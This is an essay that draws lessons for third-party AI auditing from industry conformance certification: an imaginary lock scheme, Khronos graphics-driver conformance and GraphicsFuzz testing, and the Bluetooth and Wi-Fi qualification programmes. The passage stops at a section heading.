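# What industry conformance certification suggests for third-party AI evaluation

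## How conformance certification works

In conformance certification, a body other than a product's maker formally states that the product meets a written standard. Industry consortia and governments have for decades certified products such as graphics drivers, Bluetooth headsets and smart cards. AI developers are now being told to let outsiders check their work too. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made a voluntary agreement with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, with no date set for finishing the audits. What can those auditors, and the people who will rely on their findings, learn from industries that have long used outside testers?

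Most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. When an assessment does use internal information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether it is published, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for stricter practice. An established certification regime, by contrast, has written rules on most of these points before any product arrives.

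### From specification to withdrawal

A door lock that opens by radio from its owner's phone can serve as an imaginary example. Several lock makers and phone makers form a consortium so that any certified lock will work with any certified phone. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes the general standards for certification, would call the consortium the scheme owner, meaning the organisation that develops and maintains the rules under which others test and certify.

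| Step | Who acts | Who pays | Who relies on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Consortium's engineers | Member companies | Designers of locks and phones |
| Test suite | Consortium | Member companies | Laboratories and makers |
| Laboratory report | Laboratory | Lock maker | Certification body |
| Certificate | Certification body | Lock maker | Phone makers, shops, insurers |
| Trademark licence | Consortium | Lock maker | Householders |
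| Surveillance | Certification body | Lock maker, through yearly fees | Consortium and householders |
| Withdrawal | Certification body and consortium | Lock maker, in lost sales and recalls | Anyone who trusted the logo |

The wording of the specification determines how much anyone can check later. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares two standards for a water pipe. One, a performance standard, sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and a method for testing it, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. The other requires copper of a given gauge and diameter, which excludes a steel pipe that might work equally well. The primer recommends performance standards wherever possible. For the lock, a performance standard might require the bolt to withdraw within two seconds of a valid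 command.

Next the consortium turns each requirement into a procedure with a pass mark, and these procedures make up the test suite. It has to decide how much to leave to the laboratories. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2025), a draft guide to designing such schemes, describes this as a trade-off. Loose instructions let one scheme cover many kinds of lock, but different laboratories may do quite different work under the same name. Tight instructions make the results consistent, but the scheme is then narrow and slow to take up improvements.

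The maker sends, say, five locks to a laboratory, which runs the suite and writes a report about those five. The certification body reviews the report, checks that the laboratory followed the scheme's method, and decides whether to certify the model. ISO treats this decision as the defining act of the process. The certificate can then cover every lock of that model, including thousands that no laboratory has tested, so it relies on an inference from the sample to the rest. The certificate is not in itself a legal guarantee.

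Few consumers will read the certificate. They look for a logo on the box. The consortium owns the logo as a trademark and licenses it to the maker. The consortium can enforce the licence in court, and the licence can set out what the maker must do once the certificate is no longer valid. Policing a logo takes staff and money, so Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal Agencies*, mention a simpler alternative, a public web page that lists the approved products.

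Schemes differ most in how they check products made after certification. In the simplest scheme that ISO describes, nobody checks again, and the certification body vouches only for the product type it examined. Other schemes add surveillance, meaning repeated checks on certified products. Inspectors who buy locks in shops see what customers get, including any damage in transit, but by the time they find a fault, customers are already using the locks. Testing samples from the factory can reveal a fault before the locks ship. The US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to carry out surveillance and report on it every year.

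Software complicates certification because an update from the maker can leave the lock on the door slightly different from the one the laboratory tested. The scheme therefore needs a rule on how much may change before a new assessment. RTAU, a British government unit, studied certification in other sectors for lessons on AI. Its *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) reports that a constantly changing product is difficult to certify, and that the more detailed a certificate is, the shorter its useful life tends to be.

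Suppose surveillance turns up locks that open late. Under a typical set of rules, the certification body grades the fault as minor, major or critical, and the maker must find and correct the cause by a deadline. If the maker fails, the certification body suspends the certificate and then withdraws it. The maker must stop advertising the certification, although locks already in use still carry the logo. A recall or a public notice may follow.

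### Who assesses, and what they do

ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, sorts assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the maker examines its own product. In a second-party assessment, the examiner has an interest in using the product, such as a hotel chain that tests locks before buying them. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product.

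Whether an assessment is first-party or third-party depends on who controls the assessor. An outside consultant who acts for the maker and under its control still performs a first-party assessment. By that definition, so does an outside firm that an AI developer hires and whose work it controls. Payment alone does not make an assessment first-party, because ISO defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, which is at least formally compatible with accepting a fee.

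People also use the words "testing", "audit", "certification" and "accreditation" loosely, but they have separate meanings here. Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, such as that the bolt took 1.4 seconds. Somebody else may use the result to reach a verdict. An audit gathers records, statements and other evidence and compares them with requirements set beforehand, so it suits matters that can't be tested on a bench, such as whether the factory follows up complaints. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the product meets the requirements. If the maker issues the statement, it is a self-declaration. In accreditation, a third party vouches for the competence and impartiality of the laboratory or the certification body. According to the matrix in StandardsPortal's *conformity assessment approaches*, makers and buyers can test, but only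 third parties can certify or accredit.

Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies declare their own conformance with the ISO standard for their work, so the hierarchy of outside checks ends in a self-declaration. Accreditors can also assess one another, which helps somewhat.

"Auditing" is a broader term in the AI literature. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines it as outsiders verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. The evaluation part is only possible if there are standards to audit against. Without an agreed standard, an auditor may have to weigh many factors instead of answering yes or no, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) by NTIA, the US telecommunications agency. NTIA considers it critical in such cases that auditors disclose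 their scope and method, so that readers can compare audits.

### Why certificates sell, including weak ones

A shopper can feel a lock's weight but, unlike its maker, cannot time the bolt over ten thousand openings or read the software. An older NIST guide similarly notes that a buyer cannot tell by looking whether a manufactured part meets the requirement.

In a hypothetical market, half the locks on sale are good and half are bad. A good lock costs $80 to make and is worth $100 to a buyer, while a bad one costs $30 and is worth $40. Buyers who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $70. At that price the makers of good locks lose money and leave the market. Buyers realise that only bad locks remain, and the price drops to $40. Economists call this adverse selection. If a certificate costs $10 per lock and only good locks can get it, good locks can sell for $100 again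 and their makers earn $10 on each.

But the shopper cannot see the quality of the seal either. Suppose a rival body sells a seal for $2 per lock to any maker who applies, and buyers trust both seals equally. The maker of good locks saves $8 per lock by switching. The maker of bad locks, who earned $10 on each at the old price of $40, now earns $68. Both gain from the weak seal, but the maker of bad locks gains far more. If buyers eventually realize what is happening, they may trust every seal less, including the strict one.

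Something like this seems to have happened with privacy seals on web sites. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites using ratings from SiteAdvisor, which scored sites for safety. Among sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, 5.4% were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's data, compared with 2.5% of the others. The gap remained after he controlled for traffic and, roughly, for the type of site. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, he blames lax checking. If a seal requires little proof, the sites that most need to look trustworthy will be the most eager to get it.

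TRUSTe (2006) rejected the finding. It replied that on average 12% of its applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every certified site had to change something first. But Edelman had compared certified sites with sites that had no seal, most of which had presumably never applied, so these figures do not rebut his finding. TRUSTe has a stronger case on scope. Its rules concerned the use of personal information, and a site can follow them and still do other things that a safety service would mark down. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

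Scheme owners can guard against lax certifiers with spot checks. ISO's draft guide describes checks in which the owner repeats or re-examines a certifier's past work and keeps the timing and method confidential, so that certifiers cannot know which decisions it will check.

### Working together and resisting attack

The lock has to pass two different kinds of test. One is interoperability testing, in which engineers check whether two products work together, such as whether the lock opens from a particular phone. Conformance tests help because they compare each product with the common specification, but two products can both pass and still fail together where the specification is ambiguous. Both makers want the pairing to succeed, and phones mostly send the messages that the specification describes, so a test suite can cover much of what will happen in use. When something goes wrong, the owner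 notices at once because she can't get in.

Security evaluation tests whether someone with no right to open the lock can open it anyway. A burglar can send messages that appear nowhere in the specification, freeze the lock, or attack the phone instead. No list of tests can include tricks that nobody has invented yet, so a pass means that evaluators with a certain level of skill and a certain amount of time found no way in. The result also ages in a way that an interoperability result does not, because burglars can learn a new method while the lock stays the same. Governments developed separate approaches to this problem, from the US Ware Report of 1970 on computer security to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating IT products.

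Passing one examination is poor evidence that a product would pass the other. Carnahan and Phelps mention an electrical plug that appears to fit the outlet but increases the risk of fire. A test of fit alone would pass that plug, even though the danger doesn't depend on an attacker.

AI evaluation has to provide both kinds of assurance. NTIA wants audits to cover, among other things, whether a system performs as its developer claims and whether the developer has reduced its risks far enough. A model might return correctly formatted answers to another company's program in all of a thousand trials. That is close to an interoperability result, but it would show very little about what happens when a user tries to defeat the model's safeguards.

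### Four questions for every regime

A certificate covers only the version, configuration, functions, threats and conditions of use that were tested. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can pass and still be dangerous, and a buyer who sees only the certification mark can't tell.

In their guide for federal agencies, Carnahan and Phelps advise weighing the likelihood and severity of failure against the cost of proof to decide how independent the assessor should be. They generally accept a maker's self-declaration if a failure would do little harm, if penalties are strong enough to deter, or if someone can get bad products off the market. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission requires independent testing for children's products. In 2024, NTIA found that AI developers' own evaluations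 were more mature than outside ones and benefited from better access, but were unlikely to be enough, partly because firms may judge themselves too leniently.

A maker who knows the test suite can game it through test-specific tuning, meaning changes that raise the score without a matching gain in ordinary use. For example, the lock's software could recognise the laboratory's sequence of commands and draw extra battery power to answer it quickly. Surveillance that repeated the same sequence would not detect the tuning.

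A lapse occurs when a certified product lacks what buyers took the certificate to promise, or when people keep relying on a certificate that is no longer true. The maker may lose the certificate, but Carnahan and Phelps warn that widespread failures also reduce the credibility of the label and the agency behind it. The body that can withdraw a certificate may therefore have its own reasons to avoid doing so in public.

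## Graphics standards: self-testing reviewed by competitors

A graphics driver is software that turns drawing commands from a game or browser into instructions for a graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that produces the picture. Game studios want one version of a game to run on GPUs from many companies, so those companies agree on common sets of commands. The Khronos Group, an industry consortium, publishes several of these, including OpenGL, its mobile variant OpenGL ES, and the newer Vulkan. It also controls who may use their names and logos. A laboratory did the testing in the lock example, but under Khronos's process the maker tests its own driver, and other companies in the industry, including its competitors, then have a few weeks to object.

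### From test run to logo

Under Khronos' *Conformance Process* (2024), a company must first become an "adopter" by signing an agreement and paying a fee. For Vulkan, the first year costs $95,000 for Khronos members and $120,000 for everyone else, and each renewal costs $60,000 and $75,000 respectively. There is no fee for WebGL, the version of OpenGL for web pages. An adopter can submit any number of drivers for the same fee, so Khronos earns nothing extra when a driver passes, although it needs companies to keep renewing.

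The maker downloads the test suite, adapts it to its own platform and runs it. Khronos' *OpenGL and OpenGL ES 2.0/3.X Conformance Test Instructions* tell the maker to debug any failures and change the driver until it passes. The maker uploads only the final logs, so reviewers don't learn how many attempts it took. That seems reasonable for a standard meant to make drivers behave alike, since a driver that fails at first and later passes has improved.

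For Vulkan, the maker uploads the full test logs, a record of the test source version it used, any patches it applied, and a statement naming the products. Khronos' *Vulkan CTS README* rules out anything else, so reviewers receive neither the driver nor a device. The maker must also switch off the option that saves the rendered images, so reviewers read the verdicts without seeing the images. Every test must end in one of five permitted results, including "NotSupported", so a driver can pass without having every feature the suite can test.

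Khronos then emails the other adopters, and a review period of 30 calendar days begins for an ordinary submission. The period is 7 days for an update that adds products to an earlier pass, or for a "reference submission", in which one company relies on another's pass. The working group in charge of the standard can vote to end a review early. If nobody objects, the driver becomes "conformant" and the maker may use the logo.

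Self-testing makes entry easier for small teams, who would otherwise have to pay a laboratory and wait for it. Asahi Linux, a project that reverse-engineered Apple's M1 and M2 chips, wrote an open-source driver for them. Asahi Linux's *The first conformant M1 GPU driver* (2023) reports that the driver passed tens of thousands of tests and became the only conformant OpenGL ES 3.1 driver for those chips. Vulkan required about half a million tests, and *Vulkan 1.3 on the M1 in 1 month* (2024) describes the team's aim of writing a driver in less time than the 30 days reviewers would have to check it. Individual developers don't have to join Khronos. According to Mesa's *Conformance Testing*, a guide from a large open-source driver project, the X.Org organisation can help them submit through its own membership.

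### Patches, waivers and back doors

A maker that runs the tests from source code can also edit them. Some editing is unavoidable, because the suite has to work on platforms its writers have never seen. Khronos allows such changes if the maker explains them, but it forbids changes that work around a limitation or bug in the driver.

Sometimes the test is wrong. Under the OpenGL instructions, a test has a bug if it clearly runs incorrectly, for example by crashing, or if it requires something that contradicts or exceeds the specification. Suppose a test requires a brightness between 0.499 and 0.501, while the specification allows 0.495 to 0.505. A maker whose driver produces 0.497 may correct the test, but would have to correct the driver if the specification were as strict as the test.

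The general process requires the maker to file a waiver statement for each suspected test bug, describing the problem and supplying the code that fixes it. Under the stricter current Vulkan rules, Khronos must accept a bug fix into the shared test suite before anyone can use it in a submission. Khronos introduced this requirement after most makers were apparently already following the practice. Other changes still need a waiver.

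Waivers protect a maker with a correct driver from a faulty test, and once the fix is in the shared suite, every other maker benefits. But somebody competent has to read each patch, and the applicant is helping to write a test it has to pass. The suite can also skip waived tests for a particular vendor and device, so two drivers with the same logo may have skipped different tests.

Reviewers can object to conduct as well as to test results. One listed ground is "inappropriate promotion of back doors and non-conformance" that would hurt the standard's reputation or go against the spirit of the process. Khronos doesn't define a back door. A plausible case would be a driver maker recommending that game studios turn on a setting that makes games faster by ignoring part of the standard. The driver could still pass every test with the setting off. The broad wording lets reviewers object to tricks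 that no test covers, but a maker can't be sure in advance what it forbids, and a hostile competitor could interpret it too broadly.

### How an objection proceeds

Any reviewer can file a notice that a submission has a problem. The working group then appoints a committee of at least five reviewers, none from the submitting company. A committee member contacts the company. If the company agrees to correct the submission, the review period restarts. If it disagrees, the committee votes, and it can demand a correction if at least half of its members are in favor. The company can appeal to the Khronos board, and the review stays open until the board decides.

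The committee prevents one competitor from blocking a product alone, and it requires the objector to persuade people who know the standard. However, nobody involved has to be neutral. All five committee members may come from the applicant's competitors, and the board that hears the appeal is made up of "Promoters", a class of Khronos member.

If the committee neither settles the objection nor extends the review before the review period ends, the submission passes. A competitor therefore can't delay a product launch by objecting and then not following up. The committee can extend the period if it needs more time or if the maker is slow to answer, but it must tell the board immediately, and the board can change the extension.

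The drawback is that the applicant gets the benefit of the doubt. If five busy engineers don't finish discussing an objection, the driver gets the logo. That is tolerable when the likely harm is a missing shadow in a game. A scheme for products that can injure people should probably withhold the certificate until someone has answered the objection.

### One pass, many products and no expiry

One submission can cover a family of products. For Vulkan, the products must have the same GPU core design, drivers built from the same source code and the same operating system, apart from minor revisions that do not make any previously passing test fail. The number of cores can vary. So a chip company can test one chip and list several others, and a phone maker can then cite the chip company's pass in a reference submission.

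The same rule covers driver updates, so the old pass still applies as long as the updated driver passes the old tests. Without this rule, every bug fix might have to wait 30 days for review. But the maker decides whether an update qualifies and does not have to submit logs from a new test run. The more a product differs from the one the maker originally tested, the more its logo depends on self-declaration.

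Khronos can add tests or change the pass mark at any time, but the changes do not affect drivers that have already passed or are under review. This exemption probably makes the suite better. The companies that help write the tests also sell drivers, and they would have good reason to oppose a harder test if it could take the logo away from phones they had already sold.

The drawback is that products with the same logo may have passed different versions of the tests. Even new submissions can use an older version until Khronos withdraws it. Khronos must give at least 180 days' notice before doing so, and the replacement must have been available for at least 180 days. Khronos' *Vulkan CTS* describes a partial remedy, which is that a program can check which version a Vulkan driver passed. This helps programmers, but not shoppers who see only the logo on the box.

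Khronos' general rules do not provide for surveillance of products on sale. If a fault turns up after the review has closed, Khronos can still enforce its trademark licence, but competitors no longer have an open submission to object to.

### Why Khronos published its tests

Khronos published the Vulkan tests when it launched Vulkan, and published the OpenGL and OpenGL ES tests in January 2017. The 2017 announcement, reproduced in Architosh's *Khronos Places OpenGL and OpenGL ES Conformance Tests into Open Source*, gives several reasons. Piers Daniell of NVIDIA, who chaired the OpenGL working group, said developers could now fix bugs in the tests directly and contribute new ones. Google's Pyry Haulos hoped makers of Android devices would converge on a common set of tests. Brian Paul of Mesa expected both open-source and proprietary drivers to improve. Running the tests is free, but a company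 still has to become an adopter to submit results.

Adopters had always received the source code of the tests, so publishing it did not make cheating easier for the companies with a reason to cheat. OpenGL submissions still require a set of confidential tests, but adopters can download those too. Publication mainly helped outsiders. A customer or a journalist can now buy a device, run the same tests and compare the results with the maker's claim, which makes it risky for the maker to submit a fake test log.

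A driver that treats test programs specially, as some graphics drivers have done with speed benchmarks, would pass a rerun, just like the lock that recognises the laboratory's commands. The size of the suite offers some protection, because faking half a million results would take a huge amount of work. Games would also still look wrong afterwards. But a maker would have to fake only the few tests that it couldn't pass honestly. Even engineers who don't mean to cheat may fix only the faults that the suite catches.

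To find out how much a fixed suite misses, someone has to test drivers with programs that their makers have not seen.

### Faults that the suite missed

Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues did this in *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers* (2017) with a tool called GLFuzz, later renamed GraphicsFuzz. It tests the part of the driver that compiles shaders, which are small programs that typically calculate the colour of each pixel. The driver compiles shaders on the user's device while the game or web page is running, so a studio can't check the result on every GPU beforehand.

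Graphics drivers are hard to test because nobody can say exactly what the correct picture is. The standards deliberately leave GPUs some freedom in how they round numbers, so two correct drivers can produce slightly different images. The researchers therefore used metamorphic testing, which compares answers that ought to match without knowing what they should be. For example, someone who doesn't know the sine of 1 can still test a calculator, because sin(1) must equal sin(1 + 2π). If the two answers differ, the calculator is wrong, but matching answers don't prove it is right, since a calculator that always answered 0 would also pass.

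GLFuzz begins with an ordinary shader and makes random changes that should not alter the picture. For example, it adds zero to a number, puts code inside a loop that runs exactly once, or inserts code under a condition that is never true. A good compiler would delete these additions, so GLFuzz builds them from values that the shader receives only when it runs, which keeps the compiler from removing them. The same GPU then draws both versions, and GLFuzz compares the distribution of colours in the two images, with some tolerance for rounding. If the images clearly differ, it removes the changes in batches until only a few are left that still cause the difference, which gives the driver's developers a short example to debug.

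The team tested 17 combinations of GPU and driver from seven companies: AMD, Apple, ARM, Imagination, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. Using 30,000 generated shaders, they reported more than 60 distinct bugs, with at least one in every combination. One bug let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs on a Samsung Galaxy S6, which the researchers demonstrated with a bank's web site. Another let a web page crash a Windows 10 computer with an AMD GPU as soon as someone visited the page. All seven companies confirmed and fixed at least one bug.

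The 2017 results identify those drivers by GPU, operating system and version, but not by whether Khronos had certified them as conformant, so they can't provide a failure rate for certified products. The follow-up work on Vulkan comes closer. Google bought the researchers' company in 2018 and had them use the tool to improve the official test suite. *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson, 2020) explains the reasoning: a bug in a conformant driver shows a gap in the suite, because the driver passed despite the bug.

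One of their examples crashed the shader compiler on a popular Android phone or tablet, which they do not name. The shader raised 1 to the power of 1, ignored the answer and coloured the screen red. The driver had presumably passed the Vulkan suite, because Google's compatibility tests for Android require it of any device that offers Vulkan. The researchers do not match their other bugs to entries in Khronos' list of conformant products, and some of the bugs were in shared software tools rather than in any company's driver. The evidence shows that conformant drivers can have serious faults, but not how common such faults are.

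Over 18 months the team added 122 tests that had exposed bugs and 113 that filled gaps in coverage. To find those gaps, they recorded which lines of an open-source driver ran during the official suite and which ran during a long session with their own tool, often lasting 24 hours. Any line that only their tool reached was one the suite could have tested but didn't. The suite had these gaps even though it already contained more than 550,000 tests, so its size was a poor guide to its coverage. The 235 additions made it about 0.04% larger. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) gives the eventual total only as hundreds of new tests.

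A pass is therefore weaker evidence than makers' announcements may suggest. When LunarG, a graphics software company, passed the Vulkan 1.3 suite with a driver for Apple chips, it called the driver "spec-compliant". Khronos has since listed the driver as conformant with Vulkan 1.4 too. But passing shows only that the driver gave acceptable results on the tests in one version of the suite, while the specification also covers shaders that nobody has written yet.

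Donaldson and colleagues considered proposing that the official test suite include random shaders, but quickly dropped the idea. GPU makers want a fixed number of tests that give the same result each time, and a bug in the random generator could fail a correct driver. The team also rejected adding 1,000 large generated shaders, because no expert could work out what each one was supposed to do. Instead, they tested drivers with random shaders outside the suite and turned each discovery into a short, readable test. This keeps the suite fair and predictable, but makers know every test in it. A driver could pass a new test after a partial repair that leaves the underlying fault in another form.

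### Do rivals make good reviewers?

Competitors know which tests are hard and where a suspicious patch might hide a fault, because they have run the same suite on their own hardware. An outside laboratory would need years to acquire that knowledge, and someone would have to pay it. Competitors also have a reason to review carefully, because they lose sales if another company gets the logo without doing the work.

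GPU companies also review new tests before Khronos accepts them, and one such review gives some direct evidence of their expertise. When the GraphicsFuzz team proposed several tests to detect wrong images, a reviewer quickly doubted one of them. The test relied on an expression equaling exactly 1, but the specification allows a small rounding error. One driver's result was slightly above 1, which was within the specification but stopped part of the shader from running and changed the picture. The team withdrew the other image tests as well and simplified each one before trying again.

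A company has a strong reason to look for mistakes in a new test, because its own driver might fail it. It has much less to gain from reading a competitor's logs. Suppose that stopping one undeserved pass is worth $3,000 to each of ten competitors, and that a careful review takes $5,000 of an engineer's time. The review is worth doing for the group, which gains $30,000, but each company would rather leave it to another. These numbers are invented, but any scheme that relies on unpaid reviewers has this problem.

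Competitors also have reasons not to object to each other's products. A company that objects this month may need approval for its own driver next month from the same small group of people. They all gain when a standard has many conformant products and would suffer if customers began to doubt the logo. A reviewer who finds a minor problem may therefore prefer to mention it privately or let it go. The rule that an unresolved objection counts as a pass makes it even easier to do nothing.

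Expert reviewers can also all miss the same problem. While investigating a fault in their shader optimiser, developers found that 55 tests already in the Vulkan suite contained invalid shader code. In many cases the optimiser had produced the invalid code, and the standard checking program had not detected it. GPU companies had been running these tests and reviewing each other's results. More reviewers of the same kind might not have helped, since they would all have trusted the same checking program.

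Competitors see only what the maker uploads. Khronos accepts submissions for prototypes, so the review may be over before anyone else can buy the product and repeat the tests. The logs reveal little about how a driver works, so companies can more easily show them to competitors. AI developers might find this harder, because a record of a model's answers to questions about weapons could be dangerous to share.

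The best evidence on whether competitors really check each other's submissions would be a count of the objections they have raised and won, but Khronos' review rules do not require it to publish one. Outsiders cannot tell whether an unchallenged submission had no faults to find or was never read.

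## Bluetooth and Wi-Fi: declared products and laboratory-tested products

Khronos lets competitors read a maker's test results before a driver gets the logo, but the two large wireless consortia rely on other checks. The Bluetooth Special Interest Group (Bluetooth SIG), which publishes the Bluetooth specifications and owns the trademark, accepts the maker's signed declaration, reviews the paperwork and audits some products later. Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED logo, has traditionally sent new products to independent laboratories. Both consortia mainly want products from different companies to work together, so comparing them helps show what a laboratory adds.

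### What a Bluetooth maker declares

Bluetooth SIG's *Qualification Program Reference Document* (2025) requires a company to join the consortium and qualify each product it sells under its own name. Its chip supplier can't do this for it. The company describes the product and its "design", meaning the part that implements Bluetooth, and signs a declaration that the information is complete and accurate.

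The central form is the Implementation Conformance Statement, a checklist of the features in a Bluetooth specification. The maker ticks every feature in its design. An online tool then checks that the ticks are consistent, for example that the maker hasn't ticked a feature without also ticking another that it depends on. The tool uses the ticks to generate a test plan, so the maker's own statement determines which tests the product must pass. A headphone maker that left a faulty optional feature unticked would get a shorter plan. That would break the rules, but the tool checks only the form, so someone would have to examine the headphones to discover the omission.

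Even in this system, an accredited facility must run the mandatory tests of a new design's radio and lowest layers of software. Some of these facilities serve any member, while others belong to a member and test only its own products. The maker can test the higher layers itself, in some cases with equipment it has set up on its own.

If a product fails a test, the maker must fix and retest it, or get a waiver. As at Khronos, waivers mostly cover mistakes in the tests. Bluetooth SIG also grants them for tests that no commercially available equipment can perform, if the maker can't reasonably build its own equipment. Any member with the same problem can use the waiver, which ends once the consortium corrects the error.

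Bluetooth SIG staff approve most submissions within one business day. They check that the test reports are valid and that the declared layers suit the product. The maker keeps the detailed logs in a "compliance folder" for at least a year after it stops selling the product, so the SIG normally sees less evidence than Khronos' reviewers do.

The legal wording also puts responsibility on the maker. When Crestron, which makes building control systems, registered products under an earlier version of the process, it warranted that they complied with the specification. An older declaration from the loudspeaker maker Electro-Voice includes a clause in which Bluetooth SIG makes no guarantees about the declaration.

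### Inheriting a result

Many companies buy finished earphones from a factory and put their own name on them. Such a company can cite the number of the factory's qualified design, with no checklist or test reports of its own. It can change the colour, the packaging and any functions unrelated to Bluetooth, but it must judge for itself whether a change affects Bluetooth. According to Bluetooth SIG's *Qualify your product*, the company pays a fee for its first product with a given design and nothing for later ones.

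A maker can also combine one company's qualified "controller" with another's qualified "host" to form a complete design. The controller runs the radio and the lowest layers of Bluetooth, and the host runs the software above them. The tool checks that the declared features fit together, but Bluetooth SIG requires no new tests of the pair. This saves a lot of work, since 20 controllers and 20 hosts would make 400 pairs to test. However, the process could miss faults that appear only when a particular controller and host run together.

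If a maker modifies a design in a way that alters the checklist, it must run the mandatory tests for the layers it has changed. If the checklist stays the same, the maker uses "good engineering practices" to decide which tests the change might affect, and can reuse old results for the others. A company that adapts another developer's AI model would also have to decide which of the original test results still apply.

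Inherited results can also be out of date. An unmodified layer can keep the test suite version it passed when the design first qualified, unless Bluetooth SIG has withdrawn the specification. A guide by the chip maker Texas Instruments describes an earlier rule that let companies reuse a component for three years without running newly added tests, except that urgent corrections to the specification applied immediately.

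### From audit to seizure

Since Bluetooth SIG sees so little before a product goes on sale, its system depends on checks afterwards. Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark License Enforcement Program* (2024) describes several kinds:

- Staff audit submitted documents at random, sometimes without notice, and periodically visit companies to inspect the whole compliance folder.
- They also choose qualified products at random for audit, and give the company at least 30 days' notice.
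- They can test a product at any time without notice. They typically try it with other Bluetooth products, and may send it to a laboratory if they find a problem.

Tests without notice are the most likely of these to reveal a false checklist, because the maker can't prepare a special sample. In the routine audit, according to Bluetooth SIG's *Trademark License Enforcement Audit*, staff find a product's name and model number on the company's website or in an online shop and look for them in the database of qualified products. Bluetooth SIG's *Protecting all members by ensuring proper Bluetooth product qualification* adds that audits are monthly and that members are a major source of reports. Looking up a name can only catch makers that skipped the process, not registered products that malfunction.

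Once staff find a violation, they follow a fixed schedule until the company resolves it.

| Day | Who receives a notice | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company's main contact and its qualification contact | Possible fee |
| 15 | The same two people | None |
| 30 | Every registered user at the company and its affiliates | Possible letter by post |
| 45 | Every registered user | Automatic fee |
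| 60 | Every registered user | None |
| 75 | Every registered user | Staff ask the board to vote on suspension |

The company must propose a plan to correct the problem within 75 days of the first notice. It must finish the work within 90 days of the plan's approval and within 165 days of the notice. The fees grow with the delay and with the number of audits the company has failed in the past 36 months. The schedule sets no date by which the company must stop selling the product, so a faulty one might stay in shops for months. The board can also depart from the policy whenever it wants.

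A suspension normally takes effect immediately and covers the company's affiliates too. Staff disable the company's accounts, exclude its engineers from working groups and remove its non-compliant products from the database. They may also report unqualified products to retailers.

Removal from the database is a serious penalty because customs officers and online retailers rely on the database. If customs officers can't find a product there, they may seize the shipment and eventually destroy it. Retailers may take down the listing. Because the Bluetooth name is a trademark, a private consortium can get governments to enforce its rules. A seized container probably costs a maker far more than the fees. Customs officers can confirm that a product is registered, but they can't test whether the maker's checklist is true.

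### Wi-Fi's laboratories

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) writes 802.11, the technical standard behind Wi-Fi. Wi-Fi Alliance writes test plans and issues certificates. Under Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020), a product's maker chooses and pays an "authorised test laboratory", an independent company whose staff the Alliance has trained. The maker sends the laboratory two samples. The maker's engineers may watch the tests, but they can't change the product once testing begins. The laboratory reports a pass or a failure to both the maker and the Alliance, whose own staff decide whether to grant the certificate.

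A maker can modify a failed product and resubmit it as often as it likes. Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Overview* (2020) estimates that half of all products need a second round. Its sample timetable runs from a call to the laboratory on 6 January to a certificate on 27 February. Makers can buy the same test equipment and get the software for free, so the failure rate suggests that laboratories find problems that makers' own tests miss, or that makers don't look for because the laboratory will. The rate doesn't measure how serious those problems are.

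In the laboratory, the product must work with every device in a "test bed", equipment that the Alliance has chosen. The overview describes the accompanying checks of speed and of conformance to published specifications as "limited", so the tests mostly check whether the product will work with other products. The product must also run software that lets the laboratory control it, which would make it fairly easy for a dishonest maker to detect a test in progress.

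### Shorter routes and later changes

Wi-Fi makers can also reuse earlier test results. Under the simplest route in Wi-Fi Alliance's *Wi-Fi CERTIFIED Derivative Certifications Overview* (2020), a laptop company that uses identical Wi-Fi parts in a second model can get a "derivative" certificate without another test. The chip, antenna, firmware, driver and operating system must all stay the same. The certificate costs $600 or $4,000, depending on the type of membership, and takes about two business days.

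A Wi-Fi derivative can't serve as the source for another, so every derivative certificate is one step from a tested product. Bluetooth has no such limit, because a combined design gets its own number and other companies can build on it. The Wi-Fi rule seems easy to copy, and it prevents small undeclared differences from accumulating over a long chain of companies.

The Alliance introduced a more flexible route, QuickTrack, in 2021. Under Wi-Fi Alliance's *QuickTrack Qualified Solution Policy* (2022), a chip company first puts a set of components through the full tests. Makers who build on that set may change the operating system, the antenna and some other parts, and then run lighter tests in their own laboratories. Changes to the firmware or driver may require the full tests, although the Alliance can allow the lighter ones. *Wi-Fi certification*, a customer guide from the chip company Nordic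 Semiconductor, describes QuickTrack as the route for customers who make limited changes and derivative certification as the route for those who use a certified module as it is.

The chip company may also run the full tests in its own laboratory, if the Alliance has accredited that laboratory. A product can therefore carry the Wi-Fi logo even though no independent laboratory has tested it or its components. Wi-Fi certification now differs less from Bluetooth's than it did in 2020.

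QuickTrack holds chip suppliers responsible for the results that product makers inherit from them. A supplier has to deal with complaints that its customers' products don't work with other devices. If the supplier gave materially false information in its application, the Alliance revokes its approval and the certificates of products that relied on that approval. This gives makers a reason to choose suppliers carefully.

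A Wi-Fi certificate lasts for the life of the equipment, as long as the maker remains a member in good standing. The maker must report new firmware and have the product retested after "material" changes, which may include software revisions. This rule is awkward for security updates, because a maker that waited seven weeks for a laboratory before releasing a fix for a dangerous router flaw would leave owners exposed.

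### Bluetooth chips that passed and then crashed

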